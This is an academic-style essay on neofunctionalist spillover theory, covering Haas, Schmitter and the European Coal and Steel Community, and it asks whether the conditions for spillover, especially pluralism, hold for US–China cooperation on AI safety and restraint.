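# The conditions for neofunctionalist spillover, and whether they hold between the United States and China on AI

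## What spillover is and how it is supposed to work

Neofunctionalism is a theory of how states that manage one sector jointly can end up managing others jointly, under pressure from organised groups and from the officials of their common institutions. The political scientist Ernst Haas began it in 1958 with a study of six Western European countries that had put their coal and steel industries under common rules. Its central idea is spillover, in which a joint institution gains new tasks or powers because it cannot achieve its first task without them. The idea is attractive because governments that would refuse an outright proposal to share political authority might still come to share it as they solve practical problems one at a time.

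### From Mitrany's experts to Haas's interest groups

The "functionalism" in neofunctionalism comes from David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who published the pamphlet *A Working Peace System* in 1943. According to a biographical page of the University of Bucharest, Mitrany wanted the next peace organisation to avoid the rigid constitution that had handicapped the League of Nations, and the founders of the United Nations' specialised agencies adopted his approach. He proposed starting with a problem that several countries share, giving it to an international body of experts, and shaping that body to fit the task. He expected people to give their loyalty to whatever served them well. Theiler (2022), in *International functionalism and democracy*, points out that Mitrany envisioned these agencies replacing the system of states but made no provision for democracy within them.

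Haas kept Mitrany's idea of starting with modest technical cooperation but doubted that good service alone would lead to further integration. People may be grateful to an agency that runs a railway well without pressing for a new treaty. Somebody has to want the next step and be in a position to press for it. So Haas and Leon Lindberg, the theory's other early author, looked to business associations, unions, parties and senior officials, where Mitrany had looked to the general public. Niemann and Schmitter (2009) explain in *Neofunctionalism* that Haas and Lindberg also treated the staff of the central institution as actors in their own right, with an interest in enlarging their powers. According to Schmitter's (2002) summary in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism*, member governments set the terms of the first agreement but do not alone determine what develops from it.

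"Integration" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas (1958) defined it as a process in which political actors in several countries shift their "loyalties, expectations and political activities" to a new centre, whose institutions hold or claim jurisdiction over the existing states. Lindberg's more cautious definition left out loyalties and named no end point. A decade later, Haas, Hanreider and colleagues gave a simpler definition in an encyclopedia article, *International Integration*. They defined integration as states coming to accept some new central authority, intentionally or not, without being forced, which excludes unification by conquest.

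In Haas's part of that article, spillover starts when the groups that depend on a joint institution find its performance inadequate, blame its narrow powers or its timidity, and demand that governments give it more power. These groups need not share a long-term goal. A steelmaker who wants cheaper coal and a union that wants common labour standards can press for the same new powers. The institution's first task therefore has to be valuable enough that people want to rescue it, but too narrow to succeed as it stands. Uniform road signs, one of Haas's examples, are specific enough but too trivial to lead to further integration.

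### Coal and steel, step by step

The European Coal and Steel Community joined Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. It grew out of a French plan of 1950, largely the work of the planner Jean Monnet. Germany's neighbours, recently its enemies, feared at the time that German dominance in coal and steel would hold back their own reconstruction. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) describes how the six governments gave up part of their power to regulate the coal and steel market when the Community began work in 1952, while the mines and mills stayed with their owners. A High Authority could initiate policy, help fund or prohibit investments, vet mergers and fine firms; a Council of national ministers had to assent to its policy measures; and a court settled disputes. The High Authority and the court were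 supranational institutions, joint bodies that can propose, decide or judge with some independence from their member governments.

The common market for coal, iron ore and scrap opened on 10 February 1953, and the market for steel on 1 May. According to PACE's *Establishment of the common market for steel* (1953), a report to the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, the steel market opened about three weeks late because the High Authority needed time for an expert inquiry into the taxes that each country applied to goods sold across its borders. The delay shows how work on one task can require work on another. The member states had not pooled taxation, but the High Authority had to take it into account to set up a common market in steel.

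Transport was a bigger difficulty. Coal is cheap for its weight, so its delivered price rises steeply with distance from the pit. Freight adds proportionally less to the price of steel, but a steelworks also has to bring in its raw materials, and PACE counted freight as an essential part of a steelworks' costs. Suppose governments abolish every duty on German coal bound for Belgium, but the German railway charges foreign customers more per tonne than domestic ones. The extra freight charge then raises the price of German coal in Belgium, as the tariff did. This is a plain case of functional interdependence, in which states cannot do one task well jointly unless they also do another jointly.

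The treaty's drafters anticipated the problem and required equal, published rates regardless of a firm's nationality. Applying that rule took years and proceeded from one kind of transport to the next. On 21 March 1955 the member states agreed on through railway tariffs, which price an international journey as a single trip; the EU's *Decision of the Representatives of the Governments of the Member States* (2001) terminated that agreement. The ECSC's *Agreement concerning freight rates and conditions* (1958) dealt with the Rhine, where gaps between regulated and unregulated rates were leading to a breach of the treaty. Commercial Motor's *publication of rates the background*, an article in the British trade press, describes a later High Authority decision that obliged states to publish or disclose their transport rates, including those for road haulage, so that coal and steel firms could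 detect discrimination. The court upheld the decision. These measures illustrate functional pressure very well, but they are a weaker illustration of spillover proper because the treaty had covered transport from the start.

According to Haas, industrialists, dealers and unions in coal and steel pressed for related sectors to come under the same rules, and they formed associations across borders to pursue that. Political parties also saw a chance to win policies that closed national economies had blocked, with socialists hoping for welfare policies and liberals for free trade. Civil servants who had committed themselves to joint goals found that they needed further joint controls to meet them. By 1958 the six member states had created the European Economic Community (EEC), a common market for the wider economy, and Euratom, its counterpart for atomic energy. Haas traced Euratom partly to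 the Coal and Steel Community's inability to resolve a major fuel crisis.

In Alter and Steinberg's very different account, the shortages that had motivated the Community soon vanished, and governments preferred protected national markets to a common one. France and Italy subsidised their steelmakers, Germany helped its own with tax breaks and easy credit, and in 1954 the High Authority admitted that firms broke its pricing rules more often than they followed them. Alter and Steinberg even call the opening of the market mainly symbolic, arguing that no tariffs or quotas were protecting it at the time. That is nearly right for coal and ore but overstated for steel, where PACE recorded customs barriers and quotas that governments had to remove.

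Their more damaging point is that France then rejected plans for a defence community and a political community in 1954, and the governments turned down a separate transport community. The EEC that they did build had weaker enforcement than its predecessor. The High Authority could fine firms, but the EEC's Commission could only sue for a declaration that a state had failed in its obligations. During a coal glut in 1959, the High Authority asked to use its crisis powers, and Germany, France and Italy refused.

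The sequence of events from 1952 to 1958 is undisputed, but there is disagreement over whether integration in coal and steel led to the EEC. The evidence for Haas's account is weaker than the theory's reputation suggests. Governments extended joint authority to more areas but also weakened it, which fits badly with a process in which frustrated groups demand stronger central powers. Spillover did occur in some areas, including transport, but it remains unproven that it produced the EEC.

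### Functional, political and cultivated spillover

Later writers gave separate names to the pressures that Haas and Lindberg had described together. Functional spillover is the pressure that comes from links between the tasks themselves, as with coal and freight. Niemann and Schmitter insist that such a link has no effect until people find it compelling, which they tend to do when the original goal is very important and the dependence is strong. Their best example is the abolition of checks at Europe's internal borders. Governments that wanted this concluded that they also needed common rules on visas, asylum and external frontiers, since otherwise the state with the laxest rules would in effect decide who entered all the others.

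In political spillover, groups and officials redirect their demands. A steel association that used to lobby its own ministry starts lobbying the High Authority, which gives it a stake in how much the High Authority can deliver. Haas paid most attention to such private groups, while Lindberg studied civil servants. Thousands of them were meeting one another and Commission officials in working groups and subcommittees, and Lindberg argued that these contacts would draw them toward joint solutions.

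In cultivated spillover, central officials look for chances to expand the joint enterprise and build alliances at home and abroad to act on them. Their main tool is mediation. Without a mediator, governments tend to settle on whatever the most reluctant among them will accept. A mediator with some independence can arrange a swap of concessions in related fields, so that each government feels it has gained something in return for what it gave up, and the joint institution often ends up with a larger mandate. Rosamond (2005), in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, finds that this route features less heavily in the early texts than readers suppose, though textbooks emphasize it.

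These pressures are harder to separate in practice than in theory. For example, a distorted freight rate does not change policy until a steel firm complains about it and an official drafts a rule.

### What does not count as spillover

Cooperation can grow for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with spillover. Under Lindberg's definition, which Rosamond quotes, spillover occurs when "the original goal can be assured only by taking further actions", and those actions create a need for more. If two governments sign an agreement on coal and another on fisheries five years later, that is spillover only if the coal scheme was failing without the fisheries one. Package deals are harder to distinguish from spillover, because the bargains that central officials broker also involve trading concessions. But ministers can trade a fishing quota for a vote on farm prices without either task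 depending on the other, and the trade creates no need for further action.

By the same test, warmer relations are not spillover, though more trade, summits and visiting scientists may make it more likely. Wolfram Hanrieder, who wrote on global integration in the encyclopedia article by Haas and colleagues, observed that states can interact frequently without giving up any autonomy. Governments that notice their growing dependence on one another sometimes reduce it on purpose, to keep their freedom to act or to deny an opponent an advantage.

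A joint scheme can keep doing its original task without expanding or collapsing, which Schmitter called "encapsulation." He used "spill-back" for cases in which member states withdraw from what they had already agreed. Alter and Steinberg concluded that the Coal and Steel Community, the case from which Haas derived the theory, performed its task and then disbanded, which comes close to encapsulation.

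### The boycott of 1965–66

Haas at first believed that spillover was more or less automatic. In his 1958 book he forecast a political community in Europe before the end of the EEC's twelve-year transition period. For a while events fit the forecast, as the six member states completed parts of their customs union ahead of schedule and made progress on a common farm policy.

In the summer of 1965, the French president Charles de Gaulle withdrew France's ministers from the Council and paralysed the Community for half a year, in what became known as the empty chair crisis. The quarrel had begun when the Commission proposed tying farm funding to independent revenues for the Community and wider powers for the European Parliament, a clear attempt at cultivated spillover. Lindberg (1966), in *Integration as a Source of Stress on the European Community System*, quoted de Gaulle's stated ambition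 to cooperate with East and West "without accepting any kind of dependency". A leader with that ambition may welcome cooperation but refuse any step that would make it hard to leave.

Critics, most famously Stanley Hoffmann, argued that governments might pool economic and technical matters ("low politics") but would keep control of security, sovereignty and survival ("high politics"). In a new preface of 1968, Haas regretted having set national sentiment aside. In the encyclopedia article, Haas also conceded that people may draw opposite lessons from spillover. Those who discover that a joint institution has grown beyond their intentions may like the result and push for more, or they may decide that their original aims were a mistake and retreat. Haas saw little reason to think retreat less likely, and wrote of the whole process that "there is nothing inevitable in it".

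The boycott disproved the claim that spillover is automatic, but it did not disprove the mechanism itself. As Niemann and Schmitter note, later neofunctionalists could fairly reply that the Community's tasks and authority kept expanding in the longer run. But the theory now lacked an account of when spillover happens. Rosamond shows that Haas had raised this question as early as 1961 and returned to it with Schmitter in 1964, in work on background conditions. These are features of the participating states or their relations that are present before cooperation starts and make spillover more or less likely. After the crisis, they became central to the theory. Experience outside Europe also suggested that such conditions mattered, since regional schemes in Latin America had stalled, an outcome that Haas later counted as a correct prediction. Nye (1970), in *Comparing Common Markets*, remarked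 that the model, not surprisingly, reflected its origins in the Western Europe of the late 1950s.

The United States and China in 2026 are in a very different setting. If they cooperate on technical problems of AI safety, do the conditions exist for that work to grow into restraint, meaning limits that each accepts on developing or deploying AI capabilities? If the conditions are missing, does that rule out restraint, or only restraint reached through spillover?

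## The conditions the theorists named

Between 1961 and 2006, neofunctionalists drew up at least five lists of the conditions that favour spillover. The lists overlap a good deal, but the theorists added and dropped conditions as they studied new regions, and they never settled how the conditions combine. This makes the theory hard to apply to the United States and China, which might score well on one condition and very badly on another.

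### Five lists

Rosamond traces the earliest list to a 1961 article in which Haas asked whether other regions would follow Europe's path. Haas named three features of the participating states: a high level of economic development, converging ideologies, and pluralism, meaning many organised groups free to press demands on their government and to ally with groups abroad. Under the agreement itself, governments also had to delegate some authority to a body whose task was "inherently expansive".

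Three years later, Haas and Schmitter (1964), in *Economics and Differential Patterns of Political Integration*, asked whether economic union brings political unity by itself or governments must also take deliberate political steps. They answered with a scheme of nine variables in three groups, which Nye (1965) lists in *Patterns and Catalysts in Regional Integration*. Four are background conditions: the relative size of the states; the rate of transactions, meaning the volume of trade, travel and other exchange between them compared with that with others; pluralism; and the complementarity of elites, meaning how well the expectations of each country's leading groups fit together. Two apply when the union is formed: what the governments want from it and what powers they give it. The other three apply once the union is running: how it makes decisions, whether transactions increase, and whether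 governments can adapt in a crisis.

Haas and Schmitter deliberately left out natural resources, climate and terrain. In their view, these affect integration only by changing what people want, so they would already be reflected in elites' aims. On that reasoning, a country's control of a scarce mineral matters only to the extent that it changes the leaders' plans.

Nye's model, in *Comparing Common Markets* (1970), separated structural conditions, which describe the countries, from perceptual ones, which describe what their leaders believe about the integration scheme. Schmitter published a rival model the same year and revised it in 2002.

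| List | Features of the states | Features of the scheme, or of how people see it |
|---|---|---|
| Haas, 1961 | Pluralism; economic development; converging ideologies | Authority delegated to a body with an expansive task |
| Haas and Schmitter, 1964 | Relative size; rate of transactions; pluralism; elite complementarity | Governments' purposes; powers of the union; later, decision-making style, transactions and adaptability |
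| Nye, 1970 | Economic equality; elite value complementarity; pluralism; governments' capacity to adapt | Belief that benefits are fairly shared; belief that outside circumstances make union urgent; costs that are low, hard to see or borne by outsiders |
| Schmitter, 1970 and 2002 | Relative size and power; rate of transactions; pluralism; elite value complementarity; dependence on outsiders | Fair sharing of benefits; groups organised across borders; regional identity; officials who promote new policies; effect on members' international standing |

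Pluralism appears in every row, and so does some version of compatible aims, if one counts Haas's converging ideologies. The other entries vary more. Nye turned size into economic equality and reclassified rising transactions from a condition for integration to part of the process. Once a scheme is under way, Schmitter's variables measure how much each feature has changed since the last crisis, so a country with strong but unchanging interest groups gives integration no new push.

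Niemann, a political scientist who revised the theory in the 2000s, attached a separate set of conditions to each kind of spillover. As Niemann and Schmitter summarise them, interest groups are more likely to seek joint solutions when the gains are large and easy to see and the groups have had time to learn how the joint institution works. National officials come to think alike only slowly, and hardly at all if they distrust an important colleague or if the subject becomes politically controversial. Officials of the joint institution are most effective when a powerful member state supports them.

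According to Niemann and Schmitter, functional spillover also requires that governments either fail to foresee that a first step will create pressure for a second, or want the first step enough to accept that risk. In the negotiations that led to the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, some governments saw the advantage of bringing trade in services under the common trade policy, but refused partly because they feared the Commission would use the new power to regulate services inside the Community. Governments that know about spillover may therefore be harder to integrate.

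Niemann and Schmitter also cite the political scientist Paul Pierson's point that if states manage *n* subjects jointly, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of subjects that might depend on each other. Four subjects give six pairs and eight give twenty-eight. Most of these pairs may create no pressure for new tasks, but a scheme confined to a single subject has no pairs, so any such pressure has to come from links to matters that the governments still handle separately.

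### What other regions added

The lists grew mainly because researchers applied the theory outside Europe. Studying only the six founding members, all democracies, could not show whether democracy made a difference. According to Schmitter, comparison with other regions revealed several circumstances that early neofunctionalists had taken for granted. Citizens of these democracies could organise across borders, and another organisation handled the members' external security. The divisions between large and small countries and between more and less developed ones also cut across each other, so the same states did not lose on every issue.

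East Africa was a hard case for any theory that started from economic ties. Under British rule, Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika had shared a market, a currency and many public services. In June 1963 their leaders announced that the three would federate by the end of the year, but they failed to agree on terms. Nye, who had studied the region closely, applied the nine variables to it in his 1965 article. He observed that the location of industry can be as politically charged in some places as defence is in Europe. Industry had clustered in Kenya, and in 1964 the governments had to negotiate an agreement at Kampala on how to spread it. Nye also judged that none of the three felt a compelling need to federate for defence. Two of the perceptual conditions on his 1970 list, fairly shared benefits and urgency created by outside circumstances, correspond closely to what East Africa had lacked.

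Trade among the members of the Central American Common Market, founded in 1960, grew several times over within the decade. Then El Salvador and Honduras fought a short war in 1969, and Honduras soon put tariffs back on its neighbours' goods. Schmitter concluded from his research on Central America and the Latin American Free Trade Association (LAFTA) in the 1960s that regions outside Western Europe would probably score too low on the conditions to generate much momentum towards integration. The conditions would also change at different rates. If trade grows quickly while business associations and shared aims develop slowly, governments draw different lessons from the same events and find it harder to agree on what to do next.

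Schmitter's fieldwork also convinced him that favourable changes help only up to a point. Growing trade normally encourages groups to organise across borders. But when trade grows faster than governments and firms can absorb, they may react defensively, and this is more likely where the state has little administrative capacity. He called this the hypothesis of curvilinearity. It complicates scoring conditions from low to high, since the highest value may not be the most favourable.

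The neofunctionalists also disagreed about whether political controversy helps or hinders spillover. In 1961 Haas thought that a subject had to be kept out of controversy if it was to spill over. By 1969 Schmitter held that controversy was necessary to drive spillover, because it brought new groups into the argument. Both may be right, with quiet needed at the start and controversy later, but they did not specify in their lists when one should give way to the other.

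### The Common Market and the Latin American Free Trade Association

In their 1964 scheme, Haas and Schmitter rated economic unions on each variable and then judged how likely each was to become political automatically. Their two main cases were the EEC, then six years old, and the younger LAFTA. LAFTA began under the Treaty of Montevideo of 1960, whose signatories meant to free most of their trade within twelve years by bargaining over tariffs product by product. Haas and Schmitter judged the EEC a strong candidate and LAFTA a doubtful one.

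The EEC had three large members of roughly similar weight and three small ones, while LAFTA included countries as unequal in size as Brazil and Paraguay. About 30 per cent of the six EEC countries' exports went to one another in 1958; among LAFTA's members the share was below 10 per cent when the association started. Haas and Schmitter drew on a statistical typology that grouped Brazil with Mexico, Argentina with Chile and Uruguay, and Colombia with Ecuador and Peru. Countries at such different stages of development were unlikely to want the same things from a common market. On pluralism, Haas and Schmitter cited research on the persistence of what they called premodern attitudes among Latin American businessmen. The EEC also had a Commission that could propose laws, whereas LAFTA relied on its governments to negotiate each agreement.

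Haas and Schmitter also looked for something in Latin America that could substitute for the missing conditions. They thought they might have found it in the *técnicos*, the economists and planners who staffed governments and the United Nations' regional economic commission. These officials wanted industrial development and saw a regional market as the way to get it. Integration might then advance through what Haas and Schmitter called unbalanced growth. Some members would gain more than others, the disappointed ones would provoke a crisis, and the *técnicos* could use it to win broader commitments. But Haas and Schmitter conceded that the disappointed governments might instead weaken the common institutions.

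LAFTA had stalled by the late 1960s. Its members could not agree on the next round of tariff cuts, and they postponed the deadline for free trade to 1980. Five Andean countries, unhappy with their share of the gains, formed a tighter group in 1969. In 1980 the members replaced LAFTA with a looser association that had no deadline.

Haas's later claim to have predicted this is fair about the ranking, since the EEC did much more than LAFTA in the following decades. But his 1964 scheme allowed for a crisis either to advance integration or to set it back, and gave no way to tell which to expect. It also did badly on timing in the EEC, where integration was supposed to be most nearly automatic, because de Gaulle began his boycott of the Council less than a year after the article appeared.

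### Necessary, sufficient or only helpful

The background conditions are not sufficient. The European Free Trade Association, which Britain and six other countries formed in 1960, consisted mostly of rich and pluralist democracies, but it removed industrial tariffs among its members and took on few other tasks. Neofunctionalists can explain this, because the governments had deliberately given it weak institutions and it therefore lacked a condition from the second group. But their explanation means that spillover depends on a political choice as well as on the background conditions. Schmitter also writes that if the theory's assumptions had determined who joined the Community, Switzerland should have been a member long ago and Greece should have stayed out.

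It is harder to say whether any of the conditions is necessary. The *Zollverein*, the German customs union of the nineteenth century, is a poor counterexample to the claim that members must be equal. Prussia's market dwarfed those of its partners, yet the union became a step toward German unification. Haas and Schmitter credit its success to Prussian officials, who wooed the smaller states, sometimes at a short-term loss to Prussia. But they add that it still took a war to complete unification, and Schmitter excludes conquest and organised violence from the theory. The case shows that a dominant state can make inequality bearable to its partners by accepting losses, but it leaves open whether such generosity would have been enough without war.

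Haas later wrote that the theory could explain new political communities only in countries with industrialised economies, strong interest groups and parties, and leaders who compete under constitutional rules. Taken literally, this limits where the theory applies but doesn't rule out integration elsewhere. Rosamond notes that by 1971 Haas accepted that states might form a community beyond the nation for reasons quite different from those at work in Europe. So when a condition is missing, the theory gives less reason to expect spillover, but no reason to expect every other route to agreement to fail.

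Neofunctionalists never treated most of the items as strictly necessary. In the late 1960s they searched for "structural equivalents", conditions that might make up for a low score on another, as the *técnicos* might have done for weak business associations. Schmitter describes his hypotheses as probabilistic, with room for accidents and for causes outside the model. Most items on the lists are therefore best described as "favourable", but that label is little help in judging a pair of countries that has some of the conditions and lacks others.

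### Whether the scores add up

Schmitter's first answer was the hypothesis of additivity. He proposed that actors' perceptions enter into their calculations one at a time, like variables in a regression, each raising or lowering the prediction by its own amount. In symbols, if *x*₁ to *x*₅ are a region's scores on five conditions and the *b*s are their weights, the push toward integration is

*P* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₅*x*₅.

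On this view, the absence of one condition does not cancel the others. A region with hardly any free interest groups loses what pluralism would have contributed, but enough trade can make up for the loss.

Schmitter immediately doubted his own hypothesis, calling it probably an excessive simplification. His example was a region where governments feel that the benefits are very unequal and where few groups have organised across borders. He expected the two problems together to make withdrawal much more likely than their separate effects would suggest. Suppose that each problem alone raises the chance of withdrawal by ten percentage points. If the effects simply added up, both together would raise it by twenty points, but with the interaction Schmitter expected, the increase might be forty or fifty. This is plausible because when a government feels cheated, the firms and unions that profit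 from the scheme are the most likely to argue for staying in, and this region has few of them.

At the extreme, the conditions would multiply. A region that scored 0.9 on four conditions and zero on a fifth, on a scale from zero to one, would have a promising average of 0.72 but a product of zero. Schmitter did not go that far, and nobody has shown that the conditions of integration behave this way in general.

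The mechanism of spillover suggests a more precise answer than either formula. For a joint task to grow, it must depend on something outside itself, somebody must notice and care, and that person must be able to influence a decision. These steps happen in sequence, so strength in the others cannot make up for one that fails completely. Within a step, however, one condition may substitute for another. Demands for new powers, for example, can come from firms, national officials or the staff of a joint institution. Where firms cannot organise freely, officials and staff may still press for new powers. Weak pluralism would then remove one source of pressure without stopping the process, but the absence of all three would stop it. This is an inference from the theory that no neofunctionalist tested, but it fits the search for structural equivalents better than a simple total does.

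Some conditions also may not work in the direction the lists imply. Nye counted a belief that the benefits are fairly shared as favourable. Schmitter expected governments that are content with their share to leave the scheme as it is, because they have no reason to reopen the bargain. In his model, moderately dissatisfied governments push for new tasks or stronger institutions, and very dissatisfied ones pull back. Nye's version is more intuitive, but Schmitter's is closer to Haas's original mechanism, in which disappointment with a joint institution leads people to demand more of it.

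The evidence is too thin to show which of these versions is right. A regression on five conditions and their ten pairwise interactions would have fifteen weights to estimate, and the neofunctionalists had only a handful of regional unions to compare. Schmitter admits that there were too few cases and that everything in them tended to change at once. Lindberg and his co-author Stuart Scheingold proposed counting each decision of the European Community as a separate case. That yields many more observations, but Schmitter points out that decisions within one system are too alike to add much variety. The underlying problem is that only one region has had sustained spillover, and it had every condition on the lists along with many other things, such as American protection and the memory of a recent war.

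### Can the theory be proved wrong?

Neofunctionalists named so many conditions, with no agreed way to combine them, that almost any outcome can be made to fit. Moravcsik (2005), who explains European integration through economic interests and bargaining between governments, presses this objection hardest in *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy*. He argues that neofunctionalism is a framework of separate claims, none of which implies the others, and that as a whole it is "essentially unfalsifiable". When integration slowed, neofunctionalism's defenders blamed nationalism or high politics, without saying in advance when such forces would prevail. They also coined words for the new results. Besides spillover and encapsulation, there was "spill-around", in which governments set up more specialised bodies but keep control of them, as well as "spill-back" and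 "muddle-about". Naming these outcomes does not predict them unless the theory also specifies when each will occur.

Mattli (2005), who compares cases of regional integration, makes a narrower criticism. He thinks Haas's early work on Europe was brilliant and several of its insights apply elsewhere, but that "methodological infelicities" in some of the later theorising weakened Haas's contribution to comparing regions. The 1964 scheme is open to this criticism because it condensed the politics of a whole continent into one rating per variable, and a different scholar might well have chosen different ratings. Schmitter grants the general point. He says vague definitions and unstated rules for combining observations have plagued this research, and he thinks the problem has got worse.

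Schmitter had already answered earlier critics on falsifiability in 2002, though, and he suspected they had never read his model. He names results that would count against it. One would be a rise in transactions that changed neither the perception of inequality nor the formation of groups across borders. Another would be new authority for regional institutions without any earlier change in group activity, perceived fairness, regional identity, international standing or the efforts of regional officials. If a joint scheme produced serious tensions and its members neither compensated for them nor looked for alternatives, the functionalist idea at the root of the theory would be false. Schmitter adds that prediction should improve as a scheme survives more crises, because accidents matter less, and that Europe had by then reached the stage where his variables should show their effects.

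Rosamond, defending neofunctionalism in the same journal issue as the articles by Moravcsik and Mattli, argues that critics mistake spillover for the whole theory. On his reading, early neofunctionalists had observed spillover in Europe, thought it had probably happened nowhere else, and mainly wanted to find out which conditions had produced it. If he is right, the stalled integration schemes in other regions support the theory, because it explained failure as well as success.

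This defence succeeds only in part. Most regional schemes stall, so a forecast that LAFTA would stall was not very risky, and a list of Western Europe's characteristics will always fit Western Europe best. A harder test would be a region outside Europe that met the conditions, or a scheme that deepened without them. But Moravcsik's charge also goes too far. He reports that when scholars define the separate claims precisely and test them, most turn out to hold only in exceptional cases. That is a serious finding against the theory, but it also shows that the separate claims can be tested, even though the total score cannot.

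The separate claims can be tested on two countries as well as on a region. Suppose Washington and Beijing set up a joint body for technical work on AI safety and later gave it authority over AI development. The theory would pass the test if companies, scientists or the body's own staff had first complained that it could not do its job without that authority, and had pressed both governments to grant it. If the two leaders had decided on it after a frightening accident, with no such pressure earlier, there would be restraint without spillover, and the conditions the theorists listed would explain little of it.

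## Interest groups free to organise across borders

Every list of the conditions for spillover includes pluralism, because spillover depends on somebody demanding that a joint scheme be extended. People who lose money under the scheme have to be able to complain in public, find allies abroad, and make it politically hard for their governments to ignore them. Where nobody can do this, a scheme may disappoint people for years without any government coming under pressure to extend it.

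European companies organised across borders in the 1980s through the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of heads of large firms that lobbied for the programme to complete a single European market by 1992. Niemann and Schmitter point out that firms could easily see the benefit, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than twelve. They contrast this with two cases from the 1990s in which organised interests gave little support. In talks on trade in services, the rules were so complicated that firms could not easily tell what they would gain. In an aid programme for central and eastern Europe, firms were unsure where to start lobbying. Groups that are free to organise may therefore still not lobby, and a joint standard for testing AI models is probably closer to these two cases than to the single market.

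Haas also valued pluralism because, as he argued in 1953, a pluralist society is not organised to let one idea of the national interest prevail all the time. *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005) summarises his later view that states cooperate where concern for domestic welfare outweighs concern for national power, and where groups can bring that concern into government decisions. It adds that other political systems may have "functional equivalents", different channels that serve the same purpose, so it matters a great deal whether China has one.

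### Interests, organisation and borders

People who share an interest may not be free to organise around it, and those who can organise at home may not be free to do so with foreigners. The director of a Soviet steelworks had a strong interest in cheap coal and could lobby the ministries for it, but could not start an independent association of steelworks. An American charity can campaign against a bill in Congress without permission. But if it campaigns at the request of a Chinese organisation, the Foreign Agents Registration Act may require it to register with the Justice Department as that organisation's agent.

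Western Europe was less pluralist than the early neofunctionalists had assumed. Schmitter (1974), in *Still the Century of Corporatism?*, defined pluralism as a system in which many voluntary groups compete and the state neither licenses them nor controls their leaders or demands. Under corporatism, the state recognises a limited number of associations with compulsory membership and gives each a monopoly in its field. In return, the associations accept some state control over their choice of leaders and their demands. Schmitter thought there was convincing evidence that this roughly described Sweden, Austria and the Netherlands, as well as authoritarian Portugal and Brazil.

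In 2002 Schmitter conceded that groups had found it harder to organise across European borders than neofunctionalists expected, and that the difficulty varied widely by industry and by class. He attributed some of it to corporatism. A likely reason is that an association with guaranteed access to its own ministry gains little from building a European body in which it would be one of many members.

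Integration went ahead anyway, so full pluralism cannot be necessary. In his part of the encyclopedia article he wrote with colleagues, Haas set a lower minimum. The government must tolerate dissident groups and want to placate them, but the country need not be a formal democracy. This is a better test for China than counting its associations, because a government can permit thousands of associations and still feel no need to satisfy the dissenting ones.

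Schmitter also described a "monist" system, based on the Soviet Union, in which a single party creates, funds and licenses the associations. The party gives them a role within it in exchange for control over who leads them and what they demand. Such associations may still pass on real complaints, but foreigners have reason to doubt whom they represent. Western employers had this doubt when Soviet managers took seats beside them in the International Labour Organization.

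### American groups and what they ask for

American AI politics is pluralist by any of these definitions. In 2024 large technology companies and venture capital investors campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Safety charities and several prominent scientists campaigned for it. The governor vetoed the bill but signed a narrower law on transparency a year later. AI companies also oppose one another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has argued publicly for strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, while the chip designer Nvidia has lobbied against them.

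Employees have organised separately from their companies. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories are the closest American parallel to the groups Haas studied, because they know the industry from inside and want something that no company or country can supply alone. But no joint body existed, so they could not complain that it had too little power. If the two governments set one up and it performed poorly, people like these would be well placed to press for it to have more power.

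Pluralism also leaves opponents of integration free to organise. Niemann and Schmitter accept the criticism that early neofunctionalists may have overrated interest groups and expected too much similarity in the demands on different governments. Some associations from uncompetitive industries, for example, opposed the European Union's plans to admit countries in central and eastern Europe. In the United States, companies that dislike regulation and groups that regard any agreement with Beijing as dangerous would organise against a proposal to share authority over AI with China, and they might defeat the advocates of restraint.

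The people most free to demand restraint have the least control over AI development. Employees and charities can call for a slowdown more safely than AI companies can, but they cannot carry one out. If competing companies agreed to slow down, they would expose themselves to antitrust claims, whatever their motive.

### Organising under licence in China

Chinese companies, scientists and engineers have interests in AI too, but they need official approval to organise around them. Under regulations issued in 1998, an association generally needed a state or party body to sponsor it before it could register, and officials could refuse it if a similar association already covered the same area. The government relaxed the sponsorship rule for many trade associations in the 2010s, while the Communist Party set up more branches inside them. The registration rules are close to Schmitter's definition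 of corporatism, but the party's role means the system also has much in common with monism.

Organising with foreigners is harder still. Since 2017, a foreign non-governmental organisation has needed an official Chinese sponsor and registration with the public security authorities to open an office in mainland China. To run a temporary project, it needs a Chinese partner. The law forbids it to engage in political activity or, with few exceptions, to recruit members. An American safety charity could therefore hold a workshop with a Beijing university, but could not open a branch to sign up Chinese engineers and campaign for a treaty.

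However, much research shows that people outside the top leadership influence Chinese policy. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described what scholars now call fragmented authoritarianism. The centre announces a policy, and the ministries and provinces that have to carry it out bargain over the details until it better suits their aims. In *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, Mertha (2009) argued that journalists, activists and officials from minor agencies had learned to join this bargaining.

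One of Mertha's cases is a dam planned near Dujiangyan, an irrigation system more than 2,000 years old. The dam's supporters presented it as part of a campaign to develop western China. Opponents recast the dispute as one about protecting the country's cultural heritage, which gave the Cultural Relics Bureau a legitimate reason to enter it. Officials in such agencies have some protection because they can say they are only doing their job. A seismological bureau, for instance, can warn about the geology of a dam site without fear of reprisal. An agency responsible for biological security might similarly argue that joint tests of AI models should cover more than they do.

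Scott Kennedy, in *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005), compared the steel, consumer electronics and software industries and found that companies also regularly lobbied the national government, often directly, because many of the associations meant to represent them were weak. Mertha extended his own argument to a 2001–06 trade dispute between China and the European Union over child-resistant cigarette lighters, so this kind of influence can reach international negotiations.

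Kennedy and Mertha wrote before Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012, and before the law on foreign organisations. An essay for the Japan Forum on International Relations reports that scholars now disagree over whether the bargaining model still fits China, and that some want to replace it with an entirely new perspective. Even in the more open years, activists had to avoid appearing to threaten the party's rule. Objecting to one dam is much easier than objecting to the pace of an industry that the leadership treats as a national priority.

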